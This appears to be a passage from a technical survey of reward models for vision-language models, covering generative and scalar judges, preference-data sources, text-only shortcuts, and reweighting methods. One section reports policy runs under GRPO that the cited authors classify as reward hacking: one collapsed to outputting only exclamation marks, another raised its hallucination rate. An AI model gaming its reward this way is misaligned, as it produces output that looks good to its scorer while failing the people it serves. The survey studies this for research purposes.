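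Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, applied this to a 7-billion-parameter judge. They collected 200,000 preference pairs from public datasets and had GPT-4o reason about each pair until its verdict matched the label, recording how many attempts it needed. The judge first learned to imitate this reasoning. For reinforcement learning, the team kept only the harder pairs, on which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had still failed after three. (Some of the pairs it failed on may simply have wrong labels, in which case the judge would earn its reward for agreeing with a mistake.)

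At first, the judge's reasoning sometimes favored one answer while its verdict chose the other. Training did nothing to discourage this because the reward depended only on the verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a second vision-language model check whether the reasoning supported the verdict, and added the result to the reward. This makes the reasoning consistent with the verdict, but not necessarily with the photograph. For example, the judge could still miscount the cars in a photograph as six and then prefer the answer that says six.

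Zhang and colleagues also had to keep training stable. With only two possible verdicts, the judge soon gets most pairs right. If 255 verdicts in a batch receive a reward of 1 and one receives 0, the usual normalisation gives the wrong verdict an advantage of about −16, which can produce a huge update. They therefore set any advantage more than three standard deviations from the mean to zero. This made training stable, but the judge learns nothing from the one mistake in such a batch.

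R1-Reward improved on the best earlier results by 8.4% on VL-RewardBench and 14.3% on Multimodal RewardBench, apparently in relative terms. It scored 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with the 71.9% reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy rose further when R1-Reward judged each pair five times and took the majority verdict.

*MSRL*, the paper on training a judge mainly on text, used a similar reward. The judge gets 1 point for the right verdict and 1 point for following the required format. In the later stages, it also gets 0.2 points for correctly naming the type of task, such as judging answers about an image or judging generated images.

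The judge first learned the format from 40,000 text examples with written reasons, then trained on 400,000 text-only comparisons. In the second stage, it judged 20,000 comparisons in which captions written by GPT-5 replaced the images and videos. The team also trained it to reproduce its best caption-based reasoning when given the image. The last stage used 20,000 comparisons with the original images and videos.

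With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the full method scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for a generative judge trained only on the multimodal data. Without the text stage, the score was 68.8%. Without the final stage, reinforcement learning with images, it was 72.6%, so most of the gain didn't depend on that stage. Accuracy rose by 18 points on general questions but by less than 4 on hallucinations, where the judge has to check claims against the image. This suggests that practice on text mainly improves the parts of judging that text and images share.

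*MSRL* also includes a rare direct comparison of the two basic designs, using the same base model and multimodal data. On VL-RewardBench, the scalar model was slightly better at 4 billion parameters (61.2% against 60.5%), but the generative judge was better at 8 billion (66.6% against 64.3%). Both differences are small next to the 9 points that the additional training stages added.

### Scoring all the answers at once

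In best-of-N sampling and GRPO, a reward model has to rank several answers to the same question. An ordinary scalar model scores them one at a time, reprocessing the image for each. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a scalar model that scores all the answers in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the input through the network.

The input consists of the image, the question and all the answers in a row, with a special token between them. A small network converts the hidden state at the end of each answer into a score. Training maximises the probability of the best answer,

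$$P(\text{best}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two answers. The model is based on Molmo2-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and learned from 436,000 examples. About 35% of these ranked more than two answers.

With four answers, the method was about twice as fast as separate scoring for images and up to 3.9 times as fast for video, where the visual input takes up most of the sequence. In a comparison using 73,000 training examples, it was also more accurate, averaging 64.8% over six benchmarks against 54.0% for separate scoring. With Qwen3-VL-4B as the base model, the averages were closer, at 65.1% and 63.0%, and separate scoring was better on all three image benchmarks that use pairs. The benefit of scoring the answers together therefore depends a good deal on the base model.

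Yang and colleagues then used the reward model to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO. The policy wrote four answers to each question, drawn from a set of 50,000, and trained for 500 steps. For comparison, they trained the same policy with a reward model that scored answers separately:

| Policy | WildVision (win rate) | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| GRPO, answers scored together | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |
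| GRPO, answers scored separately | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |

The bottom row is the best of four attempts. In another attempt, the policy eventually wrote only exclamation marks, whatever the input. In a third, its hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. Yang and colleagues classify both failures as reward hacking. Lowering the learning rate and strengthening the KL penalty reduced the rate to 38.5%, but the policy then did worse on WildVision than before training.

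Yang and colleagues conclude that comparing answers directly gives a more stable reward. Their experiment supports this only in part, because the successful run also used a different KL coefficient, 0.05, while the runs with separate scoring used 0.02 or 0.5. The model that scored answers separately may also have been the weaker judge, as it was in the comparison on 73,000 examples, and could have failed for that reason rather than because of how it scored answers. GPT-4 rated the policies on all three benchmarks, so the preference for long answers that Zang and colleagues describe could affect these results too. On 24 benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers, the policy performed about as well as it had before GRPO.

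### Separate scores for separate qualities

A single score mixes different kinds of quality. One answer about the train might count the cars correctly but describe the setting wrongly, and another might do the opposite. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VL-MDR, a scalar model that scores up to 21 qualities separately, including object counting, object location, common-sense reasoning and harmful content.

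VL-MDR works in three steps. From the image and question alone, it predicts which qualities matter and selects three. It then scores the answer on these. Finally, it combines the scores into a weighted average,

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \, \sigma(s_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the score for quality $k$, $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight. The weights also depend only on the image and question. They add up to 1 and are zero for the 18 qualities that VL-MDR didn't select.

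For the train, it might select counting, attributes (such as colour) and the general scene, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If answer A scored 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on these, its reward would be 0.41. If B scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, its reward would be 0.85. The separate scores show that most of the difference comes from counting, which we couldn't tell from the total rewards alone.

To get training labels for each quality, Chen and colleagues had three large vision-language models judge 414,000 existing preference pairs. They kept the 321,000 pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. This removes many wrong labels, but it probably also removes difficult pairs that were labeled correctly but that one of the judges got wrong.

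With 200,000 of these pairs as training data, an ordinary scalar model scored 60.9% on VL-RewardBench, while VL-MDR scored 70.0%. A version of VL-MDR that selected the relevant qualities for each question, but had no labels for which answer was better on each quality, scored 65.9%, so more than half of the gain came without those labels. Trained on all the data, VL-MDR scored 71.8%. But it did poorly on the safety questions in Multimodal RewardBench, scoring 51.2%, while another 7-billion-parameter reward model, MM-RLHF-Reward, scored 92.9%.

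Chen and colleagues also used several reward models to choose preference pairs for DPO. Pairs chosen by VL-MDR raised the policy's win rate on WildVision from 54.9% to 68.3%. Pairs chosen by MM-RLHF-Reward raised it to 67.1%, although that model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 51.0%. MM-RLHF-Reward may have done nearly as well because each pair combined the best- and worst-scoring of six answers, which may be easier to tell apart than the two answers in a benchmark pair.

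### How the designs compare

| Design | Work needed to rank four answers | Can the order of the answers matter? | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, separate scoring | 4 passes | No | One score per answer |
| Scalar model, single pass | 1 longer pass | Yes | One score per answer |
| VL-MDR | 4 passes | No | Three scores per answer and their weights |
| Generative judge, pairwise | 6 written comparisons, or 12 in both orders | Yes | A written reason |

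Generative judges are slower than scalar reward models because they write their verdicts token by token. Chen and colleagues measured how long several models took to judge all of VL-RewardBench on one GPU. Their figures work out at about 0.6 seconds per pair for Skywork-VL Reward and VL-MDR, 1.2 seconds for LLaVA-Critic, and 1.5 seconds for UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before giving its verdict. The gap widens with more answers. At these rates, a scalar model would rank four answers in a little over a second, while UnifiedReward-Think would take about nine seconds to compare all six pairs.

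Showing the judge all four answers at once would take less time than comparing them in pairs, but judges trained on pairs may be less accurate this way. In Yang and colleagues' tests, R1-Reward found the best of four answers about images 58.8% of the time when it compared pairs and 40.0% of the time when it chose from all four at once. GPT-5 did equally well with both methods. For STEP3-VL-10B, StepFun compared each answer with one reference answer, which requires only one comparison per answer.

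Pairwise training doesn't produce calibrated scores, which would mean the same thing for every question. Zang and colleagues found that their model's average score differed between types of task. GRPO can still use such scores because it only compares answers to the same question. Zang and colleagues also suggest using low scores to find faulty training examples, such as those with empty answers or mismatched images. A fixed threshold is riskier here, because if documents generally score lower than conversations, it would remove too many good examples about documents.

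Chen and colleagues trained VL-MDR to give equally good answers similar scores, but they list its calibration on unfamiliar data as an open question. LLaVA-Critic's pointwise ratings do have a stated scale, but in practice it depends on how GPT-4o interpreted it. B got 85 out of 100 despite describing a stationary train as moving.

Some judges have a **position bias**, meaning they tend to prefer whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so it can't have this bias. *LLaVA-Critic* compares each pair in both orders, which doubles the computation. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses random order, which takes less computation and evens out the bias over many comparisons but leaves it in each one. *MJ1* (2026) adds a reward for consistency when training the judge and reports that this eliminates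 the bias.

Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training so that their single-pass model can't learn to associate a certain position with the best answer. Position still affects what the model can compare, because each answer's score can depend on the answers before it but not on those after it. The model therefore scores the first answer without reference to the others.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't give reasons for its preferences. VL-MDR's separate scores narrow down the cause of a preference, but a low score for counting doesn't show what number the model arrived at. A generative judge can include that number in a written explanation. If it writes that answer A is wrong because the train has four cars, a person can check whether that is true by counting the cars in the photograph. To test whether the judge's verdict depends on that reason, a developer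 could change only the number in the answer.

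## What can go wrong in the preference data?

Reward models and policies trained with DPO both learn from preference pairs, and the likely errors depend on how developers made the pairs. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) separates datasets of ranked answers written by models, such as LLaVA-RLHF's, from datasets in which someone constructs one of the two answers. They may correct a flawed answer, as in RLHF-V, or corrupt a good one. The main risk in ranked pairs is a wrong label. Constructed pairs usually have the right label, but the editing can leave traces in the wording, and a model can learn to predict the label from these traces without using the image.

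### Human labels

Checking an answer against a photograph takes time, so human-labelled datasets about images are small. The LLaVA-RLHF dataset has 10,000 comparisons. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists 120,000 examples for MM-RLHF and 16,000 for M-HalDetect, whose annotators marked hallucinations clause by clause.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduced more than 10 million questions to about 30,000 for *MM-RLHF*. They grouped the images by similarity and sampled from every group. They kept questions with the same wording, because the answer to "What is in this picture?" depends on the picture. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with 72 billion parameters answered the questions about images.

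More than 50 annotators spent two months rating answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, noting their reasons, and then ranking the answers. Eight specialists checked samples and had poor ones redone. The 9,575 image questions with long answers took more than eight minutes each on average, so they alone required almost 1,300 hours of work.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this was worth the cost because AI annotators miss problems that people notice. One geometry question asked for the length of a side without giving enough information to calculate it. The AI annotator gave the top rank to an answer that included a length anyway, while the human annotator pointed out that the question had no solution.

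Their figures for GPT-4o are harder to interpret. GPT-4o chose the annotators' preferred answer in 74% of 170 test pairs. Zhang and colleagues claim that long answers are especially hard for models to judge, but GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 95% of pairs from questions with long answers and only 56% from those with short ones. Each category had ten questions, so these percentages are rough. The researchers also don't report how often their annotators agreed with each other, so we can't tell how many of the disagreements were GPT-4o's mistakes.

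In *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), people compared 200 pairs of answers about images and agreed on 76% of them. The InstructGPT labellers, who compared text, agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair had one correct label and two annotators made independent mistakes equally often, 76% agreement would mean that each was wrong on about 14% of pairs. The real error rate is probably lower, because some disagreements are about taste, such as whether a short answer is better than a detailed one.

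Random mistakes matter less as a dataset grows because they push the reward model in different directions, but mistakes that annotators share don't cancel out. If most annotators overlook small objects in the background, the reward model will learn to ignore errors about them, and collecting more labels in the same way won't correct this.

Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to put deliberate errors into one answer when all the answers to a question were equally good, and to write a correct answer when all were equally poor. This produces pairs from questions that would otherwise yield none, but the dataset then contains constructed pairs as well as human rankings.

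### Labels from a stronger model

*Silkie* (2023), which introduced the first version of VLFeedback, used GPT-4V to label answers because labelling so many by hand seemed infeasible. The dataset later grew to 82,400 questions and 399,400 preference pairs. For each question, Li, Xie and colleagues collected answers from at least four models drawn from a pool of 12. GPT-4V rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. The ratings cost about $0.004 per question, or about $330 for the whole dataset. Li, Xie and colleagues put the cost of LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons at $0.50 each, although the $3,000 total that Sun and colleagues reported works out at $0.30 each.

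GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 76% of pairs, the same rate at which the humans agreed with each other. On questions designed to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4V agreed with humans on 71% of pairs, and two humans agreed with each other on 69%. Li, Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V is a reliable substitute for human annotators.

Labels with equal agreement rates aren't necessarily equally useful. If different people make different mistakes, much of the error averages out. GPT-4V labelled the whole dataset, so any bias it has affects all the pairs in the same direction, and a reward model trained on them can learn that bias as easily as it learns what people prefer.

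Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V's ratings may favour long but inaccurate answers. Its ratings for faithfulness also had nearly the same distribution as those for helpfulness, which they think is because GPT-4V's impression of how helpful an answer was influenced its judgement of whether the answer was true. GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models in the pool, and it gave its own answers an average of 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the next-best model. It probably was the best of the 12, but we can't tell from its own ratings how much of this lead came from a bias towards its own style.

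Averaging the ratings can also make the less faithful answer the preferred one, because the label depends only on the average across helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics. For example, an answer rated 5, 3 and 5 on these qualities averages 4.33, so it is preferred to one rated 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4.00. Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may not be the best choice.

Despite these faults, the labels were useful. Li, Xie and colleagues used them to train Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, with DPO, and called the result Silkie. The training raised the model's perception score on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, from 1,439 to 1,540, and its MMHal-Bench score from 2.89 to 3.02. The researchers also tried replacing GPT-4V's ratings with two simple rules. The perception score fell to 1,334 when they always preferred the longest answer, and to 1,210 when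 they always preferred GPT-4V's own answer. GPT-4V's ratings therefore reflected more than a preference for length or for its own answers, though they may well have reflected those too.

Li, Xie and colleagues also compared 1,400 of their AI-labelled pairs with 1,400 human corrections from RLHF-V. The human data reduced hallucinations more on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores for cognition on MME and general ability on MM-Vet. The AI-labelled pairs improved perception and MM-Vet scores and left MMHal-Bench scores about the same. Because the datasets cover different tasks, this is weak evidence about whether humans or AI label better. But it suggests that developers mainly concerned with hallucination shouldn't just replace targeted human feedback with a broader set of AI labels.

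### Checking one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, kept the AI labeller but gave it an easier task. A language model first splits an answer into separate factual claims and turns each into a question that a vision-language model can answer with yes or no. "There is a bowl of apples and a knife on the table" would become "Is there a bowl of apples on the table?" and "Is there a knife on the table?" The vision-language model looks at the image and assigns a probability to each reply. If "no" is more probable than "yes", the claim counts as wrong. The answer's score is

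$$S(y) = -n_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $n_{\text{wrong}}$ is the number of wrong claims. With two answers to the same question, the one with fewer wrong claims becomes the preferred answer.

Yu and colleagues also sampled both answers in a pair from the same model with the same settings, so the answers tend to share a style and differ mostly in what they claim. In VLFeedback, different models wrote the two answers, which could therefore differ in style as well as accuracy.

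To test the claim-by-claim method, they used several kinds of labels to train LLaVA 1.5, whose descriptions contained an invented object 54.5% of the time before training. People also checked whether the preferred answer in each pair was at least as good as the rejected one:

| Labeller | Method | Pairs people agreed with | Descriptions with an invented object after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Whole answer | 66.7% | 53.1% |
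| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| OmniLMM 12B | Claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V (VLFeedback) | Whole answer | 92.3% | 37.9% |

With the same labeller, checking claims reduced the rate by more than half, while scoring whole answers barely reduced it. Labels from a smaller labeller that checked claims also did better than VLFeedback's labels from GPT-4V. But VLFeedback's answers came from a mixture of models, so the labelling method may not explain all of the difference. The agreement rates look much higher than the 76% for VLFeedback above because they count a pair as correct when people thought the answers were equally good.

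In the most demanding test, OmniLMM labelled its own answers. Human raters found that the share of its answers with a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. LLaVA-RLHF raises the concern that a reward model built from the policy will share its blind spots. Self-labelling probably still helped because a model that mentions a nonexistent knife in a long description of a kitchen can often answer correctly when asked directly whether there is a knife. The method can't help if the model gets the direct question wrong too.

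Counting wrong claims can favor short or vague answers. "There is a table" contains no errors, so it would beat a description with 20 correct details and one mistake. To limit this, the team removed pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until the average difference in length was less than one word. This prevents a general preference for short answers, but a vague answer can still beat an informative one of the same length.

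Yu and colleagues labelled LLaVA 1.5's own answers to the questions from RLHF-V. After the model was trained on these labels, 10.1% of its descriptions contained an invented object. When they replaced the preferred answers with the human-corrected ones from RLHF-V, which were more accurate, the rate rose to 25.7%. They suspect that the human answers differed from the model's in superficial ways, and that the model learned these differences instead of the difference in accuracy. They didn't test this directly.

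### Errors written on purpose

Developers can also avoid judging answers altogether. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced POVID, which treats existing answers as correct and creates worse ones to pair with them. GPT-4V inserts plausible hallucinations into the correct answer, for example by adding a knife to the description of a kitchen table. POVID also adds noise to the image until the policy can no longer recognize its contents properly and starts to hallucinate. The policy's answers to the noisy image then serve as additional rejected answers.

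As the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out, POVID puts both kinds of rejected answer into one DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi(y_l^{t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^{t} \mid x)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_l^{n} \mid x^{n})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^{n} \mid x^{n})}\right).$$

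Here $x$ is the image and question, $y_w$ is the correct answer, $y_l^{t}$ is the version that GPT-4V altered, and $y_l^{n}$ is the answer to the noisy input $x^{n}$. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of each part. Training makes the correct answer more probable and both rejected answers less probable.

No one has to decide which answer is better, so annotators can't disagree. But the labels still depend on the original answers being correct. POVID's questions come from LLaVA's training dialogues, which contain hallucinations. If a reference answer already contains one, the policy learns to repeat it.

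Results for POVID are mixed. The paper that introduced it reports fewer hallucinations and better overall performance. In Li, Xie and colleagues' tests, POVID raised LLaVA 1.5's score on MMHal-Bench from 2.42 to 2.69 but lowered its perception score on MME from 1,511 to 1,424. In Yu and colleagues' tests, POVID reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 54.5% to 48.1%, but human raters, who counted all types of hallucination, found them in 67.8% of answers with POVID and 67.1% without it.

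A reward model trained on POVID's data may also learn to recognise the errors GPT-4V inserted instead of checking the image. ByteDance avoided inserted errors for Seed1.5-VL because of this risk.

### Borrowing preferences from text

There is much more preference data about text than about images. *MSRL*, for example, took its text data from a public set of about a million labelled comparisons, more than eight times the size of MM-RLHF. Several teams have therefore trained reward models for images partly on text.

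*RoVRM* (2024), an early attempt, trains its reward model on text preferences before image preferences, in three phases that come progressively closer to the final task. Text preferences can conflict with image preferences. For instance, labellers may reward vivid detail in a story, but such detail in a description of a photograph is often invented. *RoVRM* therefore selects the text examples that best suit the next phase.

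The method represents each example by its gradient, which is the change that the example would make to the parameters of a partly trained reward model. It then compares examples by optimal transport, a measure of how much work it would take to turn one distribution into another. It keeps the text examples that are close to the data for the next phase, meaning that they would change the model in much the same way.

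Text preferences can teach a reward model to recognise whether an answer follows instructions, stays on topic and reasons correctly, but not to check a claim against an image. In the text stage of *MSRL*, the image encoder and the connector don't change. This fits the results in the previous section, where the method improved accuracy much more on general questions than on hallucinations.

Preference data seems to transfer less well from images to text than from text to images. *BaseReward* (2025) found that text data helped reward models for images, but adding image preferences to the training data didn't improve accuracy on two text benchmarks. With the same amount of text data, reward models built from text-only language models also did better on text than those built from vision-language models. *BaseReward* suggests choosing between a text reward model and a multimodal one depending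 on the input.

### Predicting the label without the image

A reward model that has learned to judge text may rely on the text even when it is also given an image. This fails on balanced data. If "The bus is red" is preferred to "The bus is blue" for one photograph and the preference is reversed for another, a reward model that ignores the image gets exactly one of the two comparisons right.

Real datasets aren't balanced like this. Let $t$ stand for a question and its two answers, and let $p(t)$ be the probability, over the images that go with them, that the first answer is better. The highest accuracy that any scorer can reach without the image is

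$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\max\big(p(t),\, 1-p(t)\big)\big].$$

For the two buses, $p$ is 0.5, so a scorer without the images can be right at most 50% of the time. If 80% of the buses were red, a scorer that always chose "red" would be right 80% of the time. Accuracy above 50% without images therefore measures how well the wording alone predicts the label.

The wording of the answers can be a legitimate clue to which one is preferred, because an answer that contradicts itself or ignores the question is worse whatever the image shows. But the wording may also predict the label only because of how the developers made the dataset. Such a pattern, called a text-only shortcut, works on new pairs from the same dataset but not on pairs from elsewhere.

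In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts in VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. These represent three ways of making pairs: labels from a model, inserted errors and human corrections. For each dataset, the team trained a scalar reward model based on InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and tested it on held-out pairs from all three. No image appeared in both training and test data. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly:

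| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy was 91.4% when training and test data came from the same dataset, but 68.1% on out-of-distribution data, meaning the other two datasets. The reward model trained on POVID made no mistakes on new POVID pairs but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V, a failure that testing only on POVID would have missed.

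The amount of training data doesn't explain the drop. VLFeedback was by far the largest of the three datasets, with about 79,000 training questions. Training on only 3,000 of them, fewer than either of the other datasets had, gave an average accuracy of 78.8% on those two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the full set.

The team then removed the images and trained the reward models again on text alone. Tested without images on their own datasets, these models scored 85.4% on VLFeedback, 99.5% on POVID and 85.5% on RLHF-V. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scores by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Reward models trained with images but tested without them lost only 2.8 points. So even with images available during training, the models had learned to predict most labels from the wording.

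The wording revealed the labels in a different way in each dataset, so the accuracy of these text-only models mostly didn't carry over to the others. If the models had learned something legitimate, such as what a well-written answer looks like, their accuracy should have carried over, because annotators of the other datasets also preferred helpful and faithful answers.

#### What gives the label away

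Preference data can teach a reward model to favor answers for their length. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V and 59.8% in VLFeedback, but only 31.5% in POVID, where GPT-4V had made the rejected answers worse by adding to them. A reward model that learned from POVID to prefer shorter answers would be wrong on about two-thirds of the pairs in RLHF-V.

To see how much the accuracy without images depended on answer length, Li, Wen and colleagues removed test pairs until the longer answer was the preferred one in half of the remaining pairs. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the text-only models must have used other patterns as well. Correcting for length, as several developers in earlier sections did, therefore leaves most of the problem in place.

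The team identified one of these patterns in POVID. When GPT-4V inserts a hallucination, it often adds descriptive details that the question didn't ask for. Suppose the question asks what the man in a photograph is holding, and the correct answer is "an umbrella." The altered answer might be "an umbrella, standing beside a parked bicycle." A reward model can learn to treat irrelevant details as a sign of the rejected answer without ever checking whether there is a bicycle. When the team slightly reworded a POVID pair, both the text-only model and the model with images chose the wrong answer.

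Li, Wen and colleagues argue that careful annotation can't remove all such patterns, because some are too subtle for people to notice. They also point out that a model learns easy patterns first. An image contains far more detail than the text, so extracting the relevant fact from it is harder than recognising a pattern in the wording. When they gave the reward model finer detail by dividing images into more sections, its accuracy on other datasets generally improved, but only slightly.

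#### Measuring reliance on the shortcut

The drop from 91.4% to 68.1% could have several causes. For example, RLHF-V's pairs often differ by only a few words, which may make them harder to judge for any reward model not trained on them. The team therefore introduced a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD).

To calculate it, they train a text-only reward model on the same data as the ordinary one and use it to divide an out-of-distribution test set in two. One part contains the pairs that the text-only model gets right, and the other contains those it gets wrong. SFD is the difference in the ordinary model's accuracy between the two parts:

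$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}(\text{text-only model right}) - \text{Acc}(\text{text-only model wrong}).$$

For example, suppose the text-only model is right on 60 of 100 pairs. The ordinary model gets 51 of those 60 right (85%) but only 18 of the other 40 (45%). Its overall accuracy is 69%, but its SFD is 40 points. On the pairs where the wording points to the wrong answer, it does worse than chance, even with the image.

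Across the six combinations of training and test data, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. Li, Wen and colleagues conclude that text-only shortcuts dominate the scores of ordinary reward models. The average probably overstates this somewhat, because both models would tend to get difficult or mislabeled pairs wrong regardless of shortcuts. Comparing two ordinary reward models in the same way would show how large a gap to expect from such pairs alone. Even so, an average gap of almost 40 points, together with the tiny drop in performance when the images were removed, is strong evidence that the reward models made little use of the images.

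### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues' remedy uses the text-only model during training. They train two reward models side by side from the same starting point, one with images and one without. For each pair, they compare the Bradley–Terry losses of the two models and calculate a weight, the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient:

$$\text{SFC} = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t},$$

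where $L$ is the loss of the model with images and $L_t$ that of the text-only model. The model with images then trains on the weighted loss $\text{SFC} \times L$. The weight counts as a fixed number when the training algorithm calculates its update, so the model can't reduce its loss by manipulating the weight.

Suppose the model with images gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 on each of two pairs, which is a loss of 0.36. If the text-only model gives the first pair's correct label a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.11 and the pair's weight is 0.11 / (0.36 + 0.11), or about 0.23. If it gives the second pair's correct label only 0.2, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.82. The second pair counts about three and a half times as much as the first. Training concentrates on pairs whose correct label is hard to predict from the text alone, where the image is most likely to matter.

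With this weighting, average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on matching data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD went down in all six combinations. The method also worked with smaller versions of InternVL2, adding 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion. Developers can discard the text-only model after training, so scoring takes no longer than before.

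The drop in accuracy on matching data is small, but it shows why shortcuts are easy to miss. A developer who compared the two reward models by accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset would pick the worse one.

The team also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, and GPT-4o judged the one that the reward model ranked highest:

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (judge sees the image) |
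|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Compared with using no reward model, the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the MM-Vet score, and the one trained on POVID lowered the LLaVA-Bench score. After reweighting, every reward model improved on that baseline, though only slightly for POVID on LLaVA-Bench.

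Reweighting doesn't fix wrong labels and may give them more influence. When a label is wrong, both models are likely to have a high loss. If the two losses are equal, the weight is 0.5, more than twice that of the easy pair in the example above. The method is therefore best suited to datasets such as POVID, whose labels are mostly right but can be guessed from the wording.

It is also unclear how common the problem is in larger human-labelled datasets. The study didn't include MM-RLHF or the human rankings from LLaVA-RLHF, and all the reward models came from one model family. Developers can check their own data at moderate cost by training a reward model without the images. If this model does almost as well on held-out pairs as one trained with images, a high score for the second model isn't evidence that it uses the images.

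### DPO can ignore the image too

DPO has no separate reward model, but it learns from the same kind of pairs and can pick up the same shortcuts. *mDPO* (2024) described this problem before Li, Wen and colleagues did and called it unconditional preference. In a test similar to theirs, *mDPO* found that a policy trained with DPO on preference pairs without the images did about as well as one trained with them.

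In the paper's examples, after ordinary DPO, a small vision-language model called Bunny often based its answer on a false description of the image in the user's question. In other cases it seemed to make an educated guess without using the image.

The fix adds pairs in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. Let $v$ be the original image and $v'$ a copy with much of the relevant content missing. With $q$ for the question and $y_w$ for the preferred answer, the additional loss is

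$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid v, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid v', q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v', q)}\right).$$

Training lowers this loss by multiplying the starting model's probability of the answer by a larger factor for the original image than for the altered one. If the factor is the same for both images, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Because the text is identical on both sides, the model can lower the loss only by responding to the difference between the images, much as a scorer has to in the example of the two buses.

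*mDPO* also adds a term that discourages the policy from making the preferred answer less probable than it was at the start of training. Ordinary DPO allows this as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. With this term, Bunny recognised and corrected the false description in the paper's example.

The new pairs could introduce another shortcut, where the policy learns to recognise that an image is incomplete instead of checking whether it supports the answer. A second real photograph that differs only in the relevant fact, such as a blue bus in place of a red one, would be a stricter comparison, but finding such photographs is much harder than making altered copies.

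## Why must reward models be tested, and how is it done?

A reward model can do well on held-out pairs from its own training data while making little use of the images, so developers need tests whose pairs and labels come from elsewhere. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built one of the first such tests for vision-language models, *VL-RewardBench*. They wrote that as the field moves towards RLHF for these models, "objective and automated evaluation becomes essential for reward modeling".

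### The argument for testing

Training can need more judgements than people can give. In a study by Li, Wei and colleagues, annotators took about 65 seconds to check a pair of answers. At 65 seconds per answer, judging the roughly 1.2 million answers in StepFun's RLHF stage for STEP3-VL-10B would have taken more than 22,000 hours. The judgements are also needed during training. Each of StepFun's 300 iterations used 4,096 new answers, so a team of 50 people would have needed about an hour and a half per iteration. Standard DPO avoids this problem because it learns from a fixed set of pairs.

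A reward model can judge an answer in a fraction of a second, but it repeats its mistakes. If it scores invented detail above a short, accurate answer, it will do so whenever such answers come up, and each update will push the policy towards inventing detail. A developer therefore needs to know what kinds of mistake the reward model makes, preferably before training starts.

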